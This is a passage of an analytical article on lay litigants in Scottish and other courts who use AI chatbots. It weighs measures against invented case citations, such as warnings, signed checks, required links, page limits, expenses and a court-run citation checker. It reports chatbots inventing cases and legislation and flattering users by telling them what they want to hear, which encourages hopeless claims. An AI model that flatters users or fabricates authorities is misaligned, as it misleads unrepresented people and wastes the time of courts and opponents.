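The number of wins alone would not show whether AI has improved access to justice. Suppose 100 people sue without AI and 40 of them win. AI then helps five more of them to win, and encourages another 100 people to sue, of whom 20 win. The success rate has fallen from 40% to 32.5%. There are 25 more winners, but also 75 more losers, some of whom owe expenses. Whether access to justice has improved depends on how large the wins and losses are and on how many of the losers had a claim worth trying.

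### The case for limits

Pentland also saw dangers. He feared that ChatGPT would bury party litigants' good points, and noted that chatbots often give English rather than Scots law and tend to tell users what they want to hear. Flattery does more harm to party litigants because they have no solicitor to tell them to settle or give up. In *Bakshi*, Sheriff Principal Ross similarly regretted that the written argument had encouraged the appellant.

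The effect may be worse in family disputes, where the parties often have to deal with each other for years. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that litigants' AI tools could undermine efforts "to de-escalate conflict". A chatbot that makes a parent's case sound stronger may also lead that parent to see compromise as defeat.

The other argument for limits is about judges' time. On 7 October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, in which a man without a lawyer told her he had relied on AI. Mach (2026), in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*, quotes her view that judges "are a limited human resource" who must organise their time to serve the wider public. She also wrote that judges will not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument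 is baseless.

Griffin complained about long, aggressive and sometimes incomprehensible documents. She suspected that AI had written some of them but did not identify any particular AI error in the case. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that judges and tribunal members had described a significant increase in their workload. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, was more cautious. He thought AI could be one of several causes of delay in the courts there, which already had too few judges to hear applications promptly.

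Griffin is right that giving attention to a hopeless argument leaves less for other people's cases. But a litigant who gets only a brief ruling from the judge may believe a chatbot's confident answers instead and appeal.

Pentland reports that Lord Reed, the President of the UK Supreme Court, told a Law Society of Scotland event that AI was enabling a "huge increase" in claims and that courts might have to "fight fire with fire" by using AI themselves. Pentland agreed, and expects AI to sort cases, summarise long documents and draft routine orders, which would let the courts accept more claims without restricting who can bring them.

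Summaries are the difficult part of this plan. If a program summarises a 300-page argument and leaves out the one good ground of appeal, a judge who reads only the summary has in effect let the program decide that ground. Pentland insists that judges must not hand over their thinking to an algorithm, so they would need to be able to check a summary against the original, which would be much easier if the original were shorter.

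### Seven measures and the two cases in Bakshi

A court could tackle invented cases in several ways. In *Bakshi*, someone noticed the two cases anyway, so a useful measure would have stopped them before the other side or the judge had to search. Assuming that the two cases really do not exist, the main options compare like this:

| Measure | Who does the work | Would it have stopped the two cases? |
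|---|---|---|
| Warning on court forms | The litigant | Possibly |
| Declaration of AI use | The litigant, then whoever checks the document | Probably not |
| Signed statement that the authorities were checked | The litigant | Yes, if the check was real |
| Copy of or link to each authority | The litigant | Almost certainly |
| Page limit | The litigant | Not reliably |
| Order for expenses | The opponent first, then the litigant | Only by deterrence |
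| Research tool provided by the court | The courts service | Yes, if she had used it |

### Warnings and declarations

The cheapest measure is a warning on the form for appeals in simple procedure. The form already has a box for legal points, and people would see a warning beside it as they fill it in. Two sentences would be enough to explain that chatbots sometimes invent cases and to give the address of the page where the courts publish their judgments. Bakshi might have looked up her cases if the form had included this information.

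But people ignore warnings, as the junior solicitor in *Cork v Smith* ignored several from the AI program. A person who has just read 11 pages of confident argument in their own favour may assume that the warning applies to other people, who are more careless or use worse chatbots.

A warning on the form would also make it harder for someone to claim ignorance later. That seems fair if the warning is short and prominent, but it would be harsh to call someone reckless for missing a paragraph deep in a guidance note.

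A declaration of AI use gives limited protection against invented cases. The man in *Jennings* disclosed that he had used ChatGPT, but his submissions still cited at least three cases that seemed not to exist. Disclosure warns the opponent and the judge to be careful, but they still have to check the citations. It might have helped James Gibb's side spot the problem with Bakshi's two cases sooner, but it would not have made her look them up before citing them.

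Honest people may also get the declaration wrong. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and a relative who drafts a document may not mention using a chatbot. If the 11 pages in *Bakshi* came from a third party, Bakshi might truthfully have declared that she had not used AI. When someone does declare AI use, the judge may be suspicious of even a sound argument.

The one real advantage of a declaration is that it lets a court collect figures, which are currently missing, on how many party litigants use AI. A tick box with no effect on the case could provide them at little cost, if people believed that ticking it would not count against them.

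### Signatures and copies

A signed statement that the authorities are genuine deals with the actual problem, whether a chatbot invented a case, a friend gave a bad reference or someone made a typing error. Some American judges already require both this kind of statement and disclosure of AI use. *A survey of guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence* cites Judge Leslie Kobayashi in Hawaii, who requires people to disclose the use of generative AI and certify that they have checked the document's accuracy.

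It is too much to ask party litigants to certify that a whole document is accurate, because that includes certifying that each case supports the argument. But a lay person can truthfully state that each case exists and that they have opened it.

The wording matters because many people would "check" a case by asking the chatbot whether it is real. A form could prevent this by requiring people to state where they found each judgment. Bakshi would then have had to give a source for two cases that nobody could find, and would probably have discovered the problem. If she had signed without looking for them, the court would at least have had a clearer basis for calling her careless.

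Requiring a copy of each cited case, or a link to it, means the court has to take less on trust. This is close to what the judges suggested in *Curran*, and of the measures a court could impose by a simple order, it is the most likely to have kept the two cases out of *Bakshi*. It also saves the opponent a lot of work, since opening a link takes a few seconds and searching for a case that doesn't exist can take an hour.

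A link to an official website is safer than text pasted into a document, because a chatbot can invent a judgment as easily as a citation but can't put it on the Scottish courts' website. When the Kirkcaldy sheriff asked the landlord firm for its sources, the firm lodged extracts from legislation that AI had made up. Similarly, when the lawyer in *Mata v Avianca* was ordered to provide copies of judgments, he filed text that ChatGPT had made up.

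Genuine cases can be hard to link to because some decisions are unreported and many older ones are mainly available in law libraries or paid databases. A fair rule would let a litigant explain where they saw the case and ask the court for help getting a copy. Pentland has said the courts should publish more of their decisions, which would reduce the need for this exception.

This measure also does not stop a litigant from attaching a real judgment that has nothing to do with the dispute, and this gap will probably grow. If models now misuse real cases more often than they invent them, most bad citations would pass the check. The judge would at least have the judgment at hand and could see the mistake by reading it.

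### Page limits and expenses

Birss wants to limit litigants in person to perhaps five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they like. He pointed out that the UK Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already have page limits, while lower courts often have none. "I think there's something to be done there, and I propose to do it," he said. He is now much better placed to do so, though only for England and Wales.

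The limit would address much of Griffin's complaint, and it would make party litigants choose their best points. This is hard without legal training, but chatbots are quite good at shortening text. People with unusually complicated cases would need a way to ask for more space.

A page limit would not reliably remove invented cases. If Bakshi had cut her 11 pages to five, and each of the two cases had a five in eleven chance of remaining, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one remained. She could also have asked a chatbot for a shorter version and received new citations.

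A court can order expenses against a litigant who cites invented cases, but only after the opponent has paid for the search for them. The opponent gets that money back only if the court orders repayment and the litigant has the money. *AI will hallucinate*, a sponsored column in Legal Futures, gives the example of a father in an English family case who cited cases that were not real and had to pay £5,900 in costs, more than Bakshi's entire claim of £4,995.

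An order of that size would discourage people who knew about it, but Bakshi already risked uncapped expenses if she lost her appeal and still filed the argument. Extra expenses could have deterred her only if she had known that the cases might be false and that the court would charge her for citing them. They make more sense against someone who refuses to withdraw a cited case after a warning.

Opponents without lawyers also need protection. A former tenant who spends two evenings searching for an invented case cited by a landlord may recover little through an order for expenses, because there is no solicitor's bill to repay. A rule requiring a link to each cited case would help that tenant more than the threat of expenses.

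### A tool from the court

The remaining option is for the court to provide something better than a free chatbot. A High Court judge recently let litigants in person recover the £1,488 cost of a legal research tool, which is about 30% of the largest claim allowed in simple procedure. Pentland worries that the price of such tools will widen the gap between large and small law firms. A person with one small claim and no lawyer is at an even greater disadvantage.

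He has suggested using AI to help people find their way through the courts, "particularly party litigants who require additional support". This could range from help with a form to a full research service. A tool that searched Scottish judgments and linked to each one would have given Bakshi real cases on shared charges, perhaps including the Dalkeith decision that favoured homeowners, though she might still have preferred a chatbot that agreed with her.

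Court staff cannot give legal advice because a court has to be neutral between the parties, and a court-run research service that recommended arguments to one of them would come close to giving advice. A losing party would also have a legitimate complaint if the court's own tool had misled them. The courts service would have to test the tool thoroughly under its AI policy and name someone responsible for it.

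A citation checker would avoid most of this. The user would paste in a document, and the program would list each case with a link to the judgment or a note that it could not find one. It would not comment on the merits, so it would favour neither side. It would also be much cheaper to build than a research service, and the Free Law Project's American lookup tool already does something similar. Such a checker would have flagged both cases in Bakshi's 11 pages.

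The court could also run the checker on every written argument as it arrives, which would be a modest version of Lord Reed's idea. The courts service would then do the work of finding invented cases, instead of party litigants and their opponents, and could catch them even if the person filing the argument hadn't read the warning or had signed the form dishonestly. If the checker can't find a case, the clerk should ask for a copy rather than assume the case is invented, because the tribunal in the Kirkcaldy case failed to find one of its own decisions.
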